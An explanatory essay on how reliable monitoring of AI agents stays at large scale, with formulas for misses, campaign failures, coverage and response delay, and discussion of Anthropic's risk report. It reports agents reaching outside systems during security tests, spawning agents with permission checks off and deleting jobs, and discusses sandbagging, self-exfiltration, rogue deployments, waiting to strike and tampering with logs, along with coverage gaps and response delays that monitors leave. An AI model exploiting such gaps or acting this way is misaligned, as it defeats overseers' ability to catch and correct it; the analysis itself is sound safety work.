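# How reliable monitoring stays when millions of AI instances run in parallel

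## What a monitor is and how its errors are counted

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside software services, or sending messages to other agents. Anthropic's usage study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a similar definition. Nobody can follow the work of a million agents, so developers give the job to a second program, called a monitor. The monitor is usually another language model working from written instructions or a smaller classifier trained on examples. It reads some part of the agent's record (the user's request, the commands, the results, and sometimes the agent's written reasoning) and returns a verdict. Many monitors first return a suspicion score, and the developer sets the threshold above which a score counts as a flag.

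Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent may do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and go further towards the user's goal than the user would allow. It may misjudge how much a command will affect. Someone may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the agent may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic had not seen in practice when it wrote the piece. A monitor's errors are counted the same way in all four cases.

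Every monitor misses some of the behavior it is meant to catch. The chance of a miss in a single run may be too small to worry anyone, but over millions of runs it produces a steady number of failures. Calculating that number requires a few definitions.

### Blocking and after-the-fact monitors

A blocking monitor checks an action before it runs and can stop it. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier does this in place of the user, who would otherwise approve commands one by one. An after-the-fact monitor checks the record once the action or the whole run is over. OpenAI uses one on the coding agents that its staff use, and human reviewers look at the more serious cases.

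The difference matters most for actions that nobody can undo. After a late flag, staff can restore a deleted file from a backup or cancel a leaked password, but they cannot take back an email to a customer. Anthropic found that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) sampled from its customers appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 in every million. The figure is rough because Claude did the classifying.

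Some monitors fall between the two types. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that follows an agent's whole sequence of actions as it unfolds and can pause the session and alert the user. Such a monitor may act too late to stop the step that triggered it but in time to stop the next one.

### Four rates from one table

An episode is one complete run of an AI agent on one task. An attempt is an episode in which the agent does something the monitor is meant to catch, whether or not it does so on purpose. For example, an episode in which an agent deletes the wrong database by mistake is an attempt. All other episodes count as harmless.

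Each episode is either an attempt or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or lets it pass. The table below uses invented numbers for 100,000 episodes, all checked by the monitor.

| | Monitor flags | Monitor lets pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless episodes | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The attempt rate, *a*, is the share of all episodes that are attempts (100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%). It describes the agent and the conditions it works in. The miss rate, *m*, or false-negative rate, is the share of attempts that the monitor sees and lets pass (10 out of 100, or 10%). The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless episodes that the monitor flags (999 out of 99,900, or 1%). Lowering the threshold for a flag reduces the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate, so the monitor disturbs more harmless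 work.

The share of passed episodes that were attempts is a poor measure of a monitor's error. In the table, it is 10 out of 98,911, or about one in 10,000. This figure is low mainly because attempts are rare, and it would be low for a poor monitor too. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The monitor in the table gave the right verdict in 98,991 cases, or 99.0%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would be right in 99.9% of cases and miss every attempt.

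Coverage, *c*, is the share of episodes that the monitor checks. In the table it is 100%. If it were 80%, and attempts were equally common in the unchecked episodes, about 20 of the 100 attempts would never reach the monitor. The miss rate would exclude those 20, because it counts only attempts in episodes that the monitor checked. A developer can therefore report an excellent miss rate despite poor coverage. Coverage can also be incomplete within an episode. Auto mode, for example, lets agents read files and edit files in the project folder without the classifier checking these actions, on the grounds that reading changes nothing and users can review the edits later.

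The miss rate *m* is an average over the kinds of attempt that occur, so it can change when the mix of attempts changes, even if the monitor stays the same. Suppose 90% of attempts come from overeager agents and the monitor misses 5% of those, while the other 10% come from prompt injection and the monitor misses 55%. The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%. If prompt injections then grow to half of all attempts, the overall miss rate rises to 30%.

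The second caution is that a miss may cause no harm. When OpenAI replayed past cases to test its new monitor, one of the misses was a command that would have killed every process the agent had permission to kill. The command timed out and never ran, but it still counts as a missed attempt under the definitions above because the monitor did nothing to prevent it.

### Errors per action and errors per episode

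Some developers count errors per action instead of per episode. Anthropic, for example, reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for auto mode, measured on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. This figure is very different when converted to a rate per episode.

Take a harmless episode in which the classifier checks 200 actions. The chance that it passes any one of them is 99.6%. If its errors are independent, meaning that an error on one action makes an error on the next neither more nor less likely, the chance that it passes all 200 is 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 45%. The chance of at least one false alarm is the remainder:

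1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

The 55% figure is calculated from Anthropic's rate, not measured, and it assumes that errors are independent. The average number of false alarms per episode is 200 × 0.004 = 0.8 with or without that assumption. If the classifier flagged every action in a few episodes and none in the others, only 0.4% of episodes would contain a false alarm. If no episode had more than one false alarm, 80% would contain one. Without some knowledge of how errors cluster, a per-action rate of 0.4% could mean that anywhere from 0.4% to 80% of episodes contain a false alarm.

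How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. In auto mode, a false alarm normally makes the agent retry once, so an alarm in half of all long episodes is tolerable. If every flagged episode went to a human reader instead, that reader would receive more than half of the harmless episodes of this length.

The miss rate per attempt can be lower than the miss rate per action, because an attempt may take several harmful actions and one flag may be enough to expose it. With a 10% miss rate per action and independent errors, an attempt that needs three harmful actions gets past the monitor 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or once in a thousand. The real rate is probably higher, because the monitor judges all three actions against the same request and much of the same context, so whatever causes it to miss the first is likely to make it miss the others.

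Some attempts also contain no single bad action. OpenAI reports that in long runs, each step can look acceptable while the sequence produces an outcome that nobody would have approved. When a monitor is tested on single actions, these attempts contain no bad action for it to miss, so a low per-action miss rate is little evidence that it would catch them. This is a good reason to use the episode as the basic unit, as the rest of the argument does except where marked "per action".

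Counting errors per episode has its own drawbacks. Episodes vary widely in length, so a single error rate averages over very short and very long ones. Anthropic measured turns in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The median was about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes in early January 2026. A developer also cannot always tell where an episode begins and ends. When customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models, the company receives separate requests that it cannot reliably group into sessions, so it had to analyse that traffic one tool call at a time.

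### How many episodes there are

The best public figures on scale are user counts for Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly active users. On 21 August, the Chinese news service Sina Finance (新浪财经, 2026) reported that, according to the head of the product, active users had passed 20 million that week. *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), adds that internal OpenAI data obtained by the broadcaster CNBC show about 20 million weekly users for the company's coding and work agents together. Some of the growth since June may therefore come from a wider definition of the product.

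Many of these people run several agents at a time. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that more than 60% of Codex users have more than one task running at once at some point in the day. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex usage data, found that more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. The extreme cases are inside OpenAI, where by June 2026 the top 1% of daily users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, according to the company's *How agents are transforming work*. That is an average of more than two and a half agents running around the clock for each person.

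These figures allow only a rough estimate of the number of episodes. If each of 20 million weekly users started one episode a week, Codex alone would run about 2.9 million episodes a day. Reaching ten million a day would take three and a half episodes per user per week. Not every request to Codex starts an agent, since Johnston and colleagues found that only 60.3% of turns used an outside tool in one week of June. Even so, ten million a day seems a modest guess for a product that people use at their jobs, and it leaves out every other company's agents.

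### The expected number of misses

Let *N* be the number of episodes in a day, and suppose the monitor looks at all of them. A randomly chosen episode is an attempt with probability *a*. If it is an attempt, the monitor misses it with probability *m*. The probability that the episode is a missed attempt is therefore *a* × *m*. Adding this up over all *N* episodes gives

expected missed attempts per day = *N* × *a* × *m*

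In this example, *N* is ten million episodes a day. We assume, for illustration, an attempt rate of one per million episodes and a miss rate of 10%. The agents then make 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10 attempts a day. On average, the monitor catches nine of them and misses one, which adds up to 365 missed attempts a year.

The formula does not require the misses to be independent, because expected values add even when events are related. An average of one miss a day can mean one miss on most days, or none for a year and then 365 in one afternoon.

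The same proportional change in any of the three factors has the same effect on the number of misses. Halving the attempt rate, by training better-behaved agents, reduces the number of misses as much as halving the miss rate. Growth in use increases that number unless the attempt rate or the miss rate falls enough to compensate. Johnston and colleagues found that weekly Codex users increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. If episodes also grew fivefold and the attempt rate stayed the same, a developer that started with a 10% miss rate would have needed to cut it to 2% in those five months to keep the number of misses constant.

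Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that with a billion people running agents, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure can produce many failures. At ten million episodes a day, a one-in-a-billion chance per episode would produce one failure every hundred days on average.

The three numbers must share a unit. If the attempt rate of one per million were per action, and each episode had 200 actions, up to 2,000 of the ten million daily episodes would be attempts instead of ten. At the same miss rate, the monitor would miss up to 200 of them.

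How much harm a given number of misses does to the deployment as a whole depends on what each missed attempt does. One miss a day may be a nuisance if it wastes an hour of a user's work, but a disaster if a single miss is enough to leak something that can't be recovered. It is also unclear whether anyone can know *a* and *m*, because the monitor doesn't flag the attempts it misses. Suppose a developer finds nine genuine attempts a day among the monitor's flags. There could be ten attempts a day and a 10% miss rate, which means one miss, or 90 attempts a day and a 90% miss rate, which means 81 misses.

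## When missed episodes become a system failure

One missed attempt a day, as in the example above, can be a routine problem or a disaster, depending on how misses combine into a system-level failure. A system-level failure is the outcome for the whole deployment that the developer uses monitoring to prevent. Three patterns matter, and each has its own formula.

A single-miss failure needs only one missed attempt. If an agent posts a hospital's patient records on a public website, the hospital cannot make them private again, however many other attempts the monitor catches.

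A campaign failure happens only if several attempts succeed before the monitor catches one. For example, agents might have to falsify ten experiments to mislead a research team, and discovering one would lead the team to check the others.

A cumulative failure builds up gradually. Each miss costs something, such as an hour of somebody's work, and the developer cares about the total.

The formulas below assume that the monitor looks at every episode and that misses are independent. Assuming independence is optimistic for instances of one model, because they share weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior) and so tend to get past a monitor in the same ways.

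### The three formulas

Start with the single-miss failure. A randomly chosen episode is a missed attempt with probability *a* × *m*, or *am* for short. The chance that none of *N* episodes is a missed attempt is 1 − *am* multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one miss is the remainder:

P(at least one miss) = 1 − (1 − *am*)ᴺ ≈ 1 − exp(−*Nam*)

Here exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The approximation is very close when *am* is tiny. *Nam* is the expected number of misses from the previous section, which was 1 a day in the example there. The chance of at least one miss on a given day is therefore 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. Over a week it is 99.9%.

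Halving the miss rate roughly halves the chance of failure when the expected number of misses is well below one, but barely changes it when that number is large. With half the miss rate, the monitor in the example would let 183 attempts through over a year instead of 365, and at least one miss would still be practically certain. The first miss would come after two days on average instead of one.

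For a campaign failure, suppose the harm needs *k* successful attempts and the first catch ends the campaign. The monitor then has to miss *k* attempts in a row:

P(campaign succeeds) = *m*ᵏ

With a 17% miss rate, a campaign that needs three successes gets through about once in 200 tries, and one that needs five about once in 7,000. Even a monitor that misses half of all attempts would let a ten-step campaign through only about once in a thousand tries, but one that misses 90% would let it through 35% of the time.

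This formula depends heavily on the first catch ending the campaign. Suppose instead that a catch stops only the agent involved, and other agents start again from zero. With a 10% miss rate, a campaign that needs three successes in a row has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding. Ten attempts a day is 3,650 a year, which is enough for about 3,300 campaigns because most end at the first attempt. About three of those campaigns would succeed. If successes before a catch also count towards the next campaign, the agents don't need an unbroken run, and the harm accumulates.

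In a cumulative failure the quantity of interest is the number of misses. When a great many episodes each have a very small chance of being a missed attempt, this number follows a Poisson distribution. Writing λ for the expected number *Nam*, the chance of exactly *x* misses is

P(*x* misses) = exp(−λ) × λˣ / *x*!

where *x*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *x*. The standard deviation is the square root of λ. With 365 expected misses a year, that is about 19, so roughly 95% of years would have between 328 and 402 misses. A hundred times as many episodes would produce a hundred times as many misses but only ten times the spread. Larger deployments therefore have higher but more predictable losses, as long as the misses really are independent.

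The distribution also gives the chance of a day with more misses than staff can handle. Suppose staff can repair the damage from up to five misses a day. If the average is one miss a day, six or more will occur on about six days in 10,000, and the chance of at least one such day in a year is about 20%.

### Why scale both hurts and helps

If a monitor misses 17% of attempts, the chance that it catches ten out of ten is 0.83¹⁰, or about 16%, which leaves an 84% chance of at least one miss. The chance that it misses all ten is 0.17¹⁰, or about 2 in 100 million.

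Both figures describe the same monitor on the same ten attempts. The monitor will probably fail if one miss is enough to cause the harm, but it will almost certainly prevent the harm if all ten attempts have to succeed.

The next table shows what happens as a deployment grows. It assumes one attempt per million episodes and a 17% miss rate, both for illustration.

| In one day | 1 million episodes | 10 million episodes |
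|---|---|---|
| Expected attempts | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one missed attempt | 16% | 82% |
| Chance that the monitor catches no attempt | 44% | 0.02% |

The 82% differs slightly from the 84% above because the number of attempts now varies around ten from day to day. The 44% includes days when no agent makes an attempt.

Running more episodes makes a failure from a single miss much more likely, but it also lets the developer discover a harmful tendency much sooner. The average wait for the first catch is 1.2 days at one million episodes a day and about three hours at ten million. A small developer whose agents have the same tendency could go days without knowing about it.

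A larger deployment does not lower the chance that a particular campaign succeeds, because *m*ᵏ does not depend on the number of episodes in the deployment. It helps by supplying early evidence, but only if the developer acts on that evidence everywhere. If the developer stops only the agent it caught, a larger deployment means more campaigns and so more successful ones.

### The miss rate a target requires

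A developer can also run the single-miss formula backwards. Let *p* be the highest chance of failure it will accept over some period. Setting 1 − exp(−*Nam*) equal to *p* and solving for the miss rate gives

*m* = −ln(1 − *p*) / (*Na*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For small *p*, the numerator is almost equal to *p*, so the required miss rate is roughly the acceptable chance of failure divided by the expected number of attempts.

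Suppose a deployment runs 10 billion episodes a year, or about 27 million a day. At one attempt per million episodes, its agents make 10,000 attempts a year. If the developer accepts a 1% chance of any miss in a year, the monitor can miss at most 0.01005 / 10,000 of those attempts, or about one in a million.

The requirement changes a great deal with the attempt rate, as the following calculations for the same 10 billion episodes show.

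| Expected attempts a year | Required miss rate for a 1% yearly chance of any miss | For a 10% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 95,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 950 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 95 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 9.5 |

A monitor with a 10% miss rate would let about 1,000 of the 10,000 attempts through. To reach the 1% target with that monitor, the developer would need agents that make an attempt only once in 100 billion episodes, or once in ten years at this volume.

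This calculation includes only attempts where a single miss is enough to cause a system failure, which excludes cases such as an agent deleting a temporary file without permission. A developer should therefore use the attempt rate and miss rate for disastrous actions specifically. That attempt rate may be far below one per million.

Many missed attempts would still fail for other reasons, such as a stolen password that no longer works. If a share *q* of missed attempts causes the harm, the chance of system failure becomes 1 − exp(−*Namq*). With *q* at one in a thousand, the required miss rate in the main example rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. This looser requirement depends on other defenses and on the limits of the agent's abilities, so a more capable model may require a lower miss rate.

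### Anthropic's argument from repeated attempts

Nobody has a monitor known to miss only one attempt in a million, so a developer has good reason to ask whether the harm it fears follows the single-miss pattern. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies on the campaign pattern for a large class of dangers, namely catastrophic harm from misalignment. Misalignment here roughly means that a model acts on reasoning a well-informed person would find clearly objectionable. For example, a model might sabotage safety research or plant hidden weaknesses in code to help later models.

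Anthropic claims that it would probably prevent or limit such harm when the threat is reversible and arises from use of the models inside the company. The argument has four steps:

1. A model that takes harmful actions would probably do so many times.
2. Many of those attempts would probably happen where monitoring looks.
3. Monitoring would then probably catch at least one.
4. After a catch, Anthropic would probably be able to limit the harm.

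Each step depends on the one before, so the probabilities multiply. To illustrate, if each of the four steps had a 90% chance of holding, the whole chain would have a 66% chance (0.9⁴).

If monitoring catches any given attempt with probability *d*, the chance that it catches at least one of *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ. Suppose monitoring covers half of the attempts and misses 17% of those. Then *d* is 0.5 × 0.83, or 41.5%, and the chance of catching at least one of six attempts is 96%. A mediocre monitor can therefore support a fairly strong conclusion if there are many attempts.

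The claim leaves out diffuse sandbagging, in which a model quietly holds back effort across many tasks, because that harm is spread too thinly to show up as separate attempts. Anthropic argues that sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that the company might well notice it. The claim also leaves out customers' use of the models. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely from that use than from internal use, but calls its mitigation only "somewhat likely".

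### Few attempts

A harmful tendency that appears only in rare conditions may produce very few attempts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first found three incidents of unauthorized access to other organizations' systems among about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access. That is about one per 47,000 transcripts, in tests that asked the model to practise hacking. Ordinary work would presumably produce fewer.

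A capable model might also wait before using a harmful strategy. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's report, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that models may start using such a strategy only when they judge it likely to work and worth the risk. This could be well after they become able to carry it out. A developer would then see no attempts for a long time and could wrongly conclude that the model was well behaved.

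Anthropic has a good answer for harm that requires many successes, since a model that makes only two attempts cannot succeed ten times. Waiting can delay the attempts, but it cannot reduce the number that the harm requires. Some evidence also suggests that a tendency recurs under the right conditions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs the agents acted against real targets on the internet. These figures come from a security blogger's post on the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The institute had removed the usual safeguards and allowed internet access, so the test is a poor guide to how often this happens in normal use. But it shows that an action that looks exceptional in one run can recur when other instances face the same task.

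The answer is weaker when two or three successes are enough to cause harm, and weaker still when the attempts come close together. A thousand instances that encounter the same rare condition in the same hour could complete a campaign before anyone reacts to the first flag.

A hidden weakness in a program is "reversible" in that an engineer who finds it can remove it, but it stays there until someone does, and one missed attempt may be enough to introduce it. The repeated-attempts argument therefore applies to such cases only if the agent needs several chances to cause the harm, or leaves traces that give staff several chances to find it.

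### Attempts outside the monitor's view

The value of *d* depends on the share of attempts that monitoring covers, and attempts may be concentrated where there is no monitoring. In one incident that Anthropic disclosed, for example, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither logging nor automated monitoring covered this employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of other computing jobs. Staff found out because jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

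The blog post also reports that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in a part of its traffic that it sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, the chance of sampling even one of four incidents works out to less than 1%.

A company may not know that its monitoring has a gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that lasted eleven months. The setting that switched the filters off also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. This case weakens any argument that assumes a monitoring system was running as officially described. It is not evidence that agents exploit gaps, because this gap concerned people who might misuse a model.

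Anthropic can reply that incomplete monitoring is enough against a model that doesn't know where the gaps are. Its attempts would be scattered over all the places where people use it, and the busiest would offer many chances to catch one. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses of the monitoring, they did not name the ones that worried the company. This result is reassuring about accidental or impulsive harm, but less so about a model with a reason to hide what it knows. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps.

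The deleted jobs point to a simpler problem, which doesn't require agents to know they are unmonitored. The conditions that left these agents unmonitored also left them without permission checks. Agents with unusual freedom may be both more likely to do damage and less likely to be monitored. If so, average monitoring coverage across all episodes overstates the coverage of harmful attempts.

### Flags that nobody recognizes in time

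Detecting misbehavior helps only if someone understands what it means. Mowshowitz doubts the claim that a model could not succeed even once without exposing itself, because developers already detect and tolerate a good deal of misbehavior. They might mistake a sign of a dangerous tendency for another case of an overeager agent, and the campaign would then continue even though the monitor had flagged the behavior.

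A reasonable defense is that Anthropic's monitors look for particular kinds of action, including sabotaging a task and trying to make agents harder to observe. Staff can respond to an agent that tampers with its own monitor without first working out its motive. This defense is weaker when an innocent mistake could produce the same result, such as a wrong number in an experiment.

Incidents can also go unrecognized for months. A search of old transcripts revealed Anthropic's security-test incidents. According to Mowshowitz, the search was a response to events at OpenAI. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August 2026 while preparing material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident in it, from January. A campaign that began in January would have had about seven months to proceed before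 anyone discovered it.

In a much wider search, Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan selected. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else of similar or worse severity. This is substantial evidence against a large hidden series of similar incidents, although it depends on the search methods being able to detect them.

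A later search also depends on the transcripts being complete and accurate. Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning, and that current models still seem fairly bad at hiding what they do. Rein recommends protecting the systems that record and display agents' work as strictly as any other critical security system. If an agent can alter the record, a later search may miss all of the agent's attempts at once.

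### Response delay

Agents can do a lot between detection and response. In one case at OpenAI that Rein links to, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes. A person began to review it three minutes later, but the run was not stopped for another two and a half hours. In a deployment with ten attempts a day, just over one further attempt would begin in that time on average.

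A delay changes the campaign formula. Consider an after-the-fact monitor, so that even a flagged attempt has already had its effect, and suppose *r* further attempts go through between the first flag and an effective response. To complete *k* harmful acts, the agents now have to avoid a flag only on the first *k* − 1 − *r* of them. As long as *r* is smaller than *k*, the chance of success is

P(campaign succeeds) = *m*ᵏ⁻¹⁻ʳ

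The table applies this to a campaign of ten acts and a 17% miss rate.

| Monitor and response | Chance that all ten acts succeed |
|---|---|
| Blocking monitor, the first catch ends the campaign | 2 in 100 million |
| After-the-fact monitor, immediate response | 1 in 8 million |
| After-the-fact monitor, five more acts before the response | 1 in 1,200 |
| After-the-fact monitor, eight more acts before the response | 17% |
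| After-the-fact monitor, nine more acts before the response | 100% |

The protection disappears quickly once the delay is long enough for most of the campaign to take place. It depends on how many attempts fit into the delay, so a response time of three hours may be excellent for a small deployment and useless for a large one. As a deployment grows, the first flag comes sooner, but more attempts also occur before the response unless the response becomes proportionally faster.

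An after-the-fact monitor cannot prevent a single-miss failure, because the harmful act takes effect before the monitor reviews it. In the formula, setting *k* to 1 makes the exponent zero, so the act has a 100% chance of success whatever the miss rate. The monitor can still alert staff to what happened and help them prevent the next case.

Once developers understand a problem, they can withdraw a model or change its permissions everywhere at once, which is a great advantage over, say, a bank with a dishonest group of employees. After the deleted jobs, Anthropic added blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping permission checks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the new rules the company set after the security-test incidents. Security tests should by default run in an isolated computing environment without internet access,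 and staff should verify the setup before each test.

These are sensible repairs, and they support the claim that detection leads to action. But they came after the damage, and each addresses a route the agents had already used. That may be enough for a campaign of many steps, because closing the route stops the remaining steps. A model with a persistent harmful tendency might find another route, and then the developer needs to change the model as well as the permissions.

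### Irreversible threats

Anthropic treats irreversible threats in a separate claim. This is necessary because the chance of catching at least one attempt is of little use if an earlier attempt has already done permanent damage. The company's *2025 pilot risk report* made the same distinction, finding strong reassurance against harm that would require long, reliable execution without detection, but less against one-off actions (Anthropic, 2025).

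In its 2026 argument, Anthropic first identifies the two ways it thinks internal use is most likely to cause irreversible harm. In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights to computers outside the company and runs there unsupervised. In a persistent rogue deployment, a model keeps itself running inside the company's systems, hidden from staff. Anthropic argues that it would probably stop either one in time to prevent a catastrophe.

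This can be a good argument even though the single-miss formula applies, because a defender may be able to turn one act into many. Anthropic's listed controls include limits on how much data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. If a limit forces a model to copy its weights in ten separate transfers, and staff can still stop the copying after any of them, the transfers behave like a campaign. If a blocking monitor had an independent 17% chance of missing each transfer, all ten would get through about 2 times in 100 million. Ten similar transfers are unlikely to be independent, so the real chance would be higher, but the monitor would still have more chances to stop the copying than if it happened in a single transfer.

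A rogue deployment has to keep running, use computing power and avoid discovery, and staff have another chance to find it each day. Mowshowitz accepts that a deployment as extensive as the one Anthropic describes would probably be discovered. But he objects that this conclusion depends largely on the demanding definition, since a smaller deployment could be harder to find.

Mowshowitz disagrees more sharply about self-exfiltration. He doubts that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from escaping, and that it could limit the harm if they did. I think the second doubt is harder to answer.

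Once a copy runs on outside computers, the company can no longer switch it off or change its permissions, so the company loses the advantage of acting on every copy at once.

Anthropic's best reply is that a model would have to get many things right to escape and then cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough. In the formula 1 − exp(−*Namq*), this is a claim that *q*, the share of missed attempts that lead to the harm, is very small. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) came to a similar view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

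A low *q* can keep the chance of failure small even with a mediocre monitor, but a *q* that is low for one generation of models may not stay low for the next. Anthropic lists the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies will change suddenly as models grow. If *q* rose from one in a million to one in a thousand and the number of attempts stayed the same, the monitor's miss rate would have to be a thousand times lower to keep the same chance of failure.

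## How coverage, false alarms and human review change the miss rate

A developer that needs far fewer misses may gain little from a better monitor, because an attempt can be missed at any of several steps. The monitor has to check the episode and flag it, and a reviewer then has to recognize the flag as real and act on it.

Let *h* be the share of flagged attempts that reviewers uphold and act on. The chance that the whole pipeline catches an attempt is

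*d* = *c* × (1 − *m*) × *h*

Suppose the monitor checks half of all attempts and misses 17% of those, and reviewers act on 80% of the attempts it flags. Then *d*, the share of attempts the pipeline catches, is 0.5 × 0.83 × 0.8, or 33%. The pipeline misses the other 67%, although the developer can truthfully report a miss rate of 17% on the attempts the monitor checks. A monitor that caught every attempt it checked would raise *d* only to 40%, while full coverage would raise it to 66%.

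Each factor in the formula is a rate among only the attempts that reached that step, so the steps don't need to be independent. For the same reason, *c* here has to be the share of attempts that the monitor checks, which can differ from the share of all episodes it checks.

Developers have published little about the later steps. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about monitoring their internal agents after the fact. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the harmful actions a misaligned model might take, but not how many of those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence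 that it catches subtle cases if employees notice only the obvious ones.

GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of output they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate. Multiplying these three shares gives an estimate of *d*, provided the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a public measure of how well people oversee agents' actions, and includes a snapshot of the company's own figures.

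### Coverage by type of traffic

The table below shows coverage rates for Anthropic's internal traffic from the company's Risk Report of August 2026, as summarized in the security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The last two columns are this report's own calculations, which apply an illustrative 17% miss rate to every row and treat each attempt as a single independent draw.

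| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked | Chance of flagging one attempt | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of one flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All | 83% | 2 |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 4.2% | 71 |
| Tool calls with real effects, from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | 21% | 13 |
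| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 0.17% | 1,800 |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.017% | 18,000 |

The last column comes from setting 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ equal to 95% and solving for *n*, without counting human review. At 0.2% coverage, *d* is 0.002 × 0.83, or 0.00166, and *n* is about 1,800. A perfect monitor would lower *n* only to about 1,500, while doubling the coverage with the same monitor would lower it to about 900.

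These figures depend on whether the developer randomly samples whole episodes or single actions. Long episodes are more likely to be sampled than short ones only if the developer samples single actions, because each action is another chance to be picked. According to the post, about half of the text from agent software reaches the prompt-reading monitor at some point. That is more than 25%, presumably because the prompt of a sampled call contains earlier steps of the same episode.

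The chance of sampling part of an incident can depend heavily on whether a company samples single actions or whole episodes. In one of the security-test incidents, Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took about 1,880 actions during a run in which it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Anthropic later ran its after-the-fact monitor on the run, and it flagged about 1% of the actions, or roughly 19. If the company had sampled single actions at 0.2%, the chance of picking at least one of those 19 would have been 1 − 0.998¹⁹, or about 4%. When Anthropic hid the model's written reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about 50% of the actions, which would raise the chance to 85%. If the company had sampled whole episodes at 0.2%, the chance would have been at most 0.2% in both cases. The earlier figure of less than 1% for sampling any of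 four incidents also treats each incident as a single draw.

Low coverage therefore matters less when an attempt takes hundreds of visible steps, and the monitor's quality is more important. The table applies to attempts that consist of one command.

A developer can also check some kinds of episodes more often than others. Suppose 10% of episodes account for 80% of attempts. Checking all of those and 0.2% of the rest would cover about 80% of attempts with only about 10% of episodes checked. Anthropic's higher rate for tool calls with real effects is an example of this approach. It works only if the developer guesses correctly where attempts occur and its agents can't change which group their episodes fall into. According to the blog post, Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the system found several new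 vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

Anthropic guessed wrong in the case of security tests. It wrote at the end of August that it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but had generally run automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of test transcripts. It has since extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models, so the rates in the table are out of date. But a type of use can count as monitored even if the monitor reads only a sample of it, so the gain depends on the new sampling rates.

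### The 2026 transcript searches

A developer that stores its transcripts can make up for low coverage by searching them later. Anthropic began searching for its security-test incidents on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found the first three incidents within a day, and that the earliest dated from April. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, because four runs of one test attacked the same organization. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

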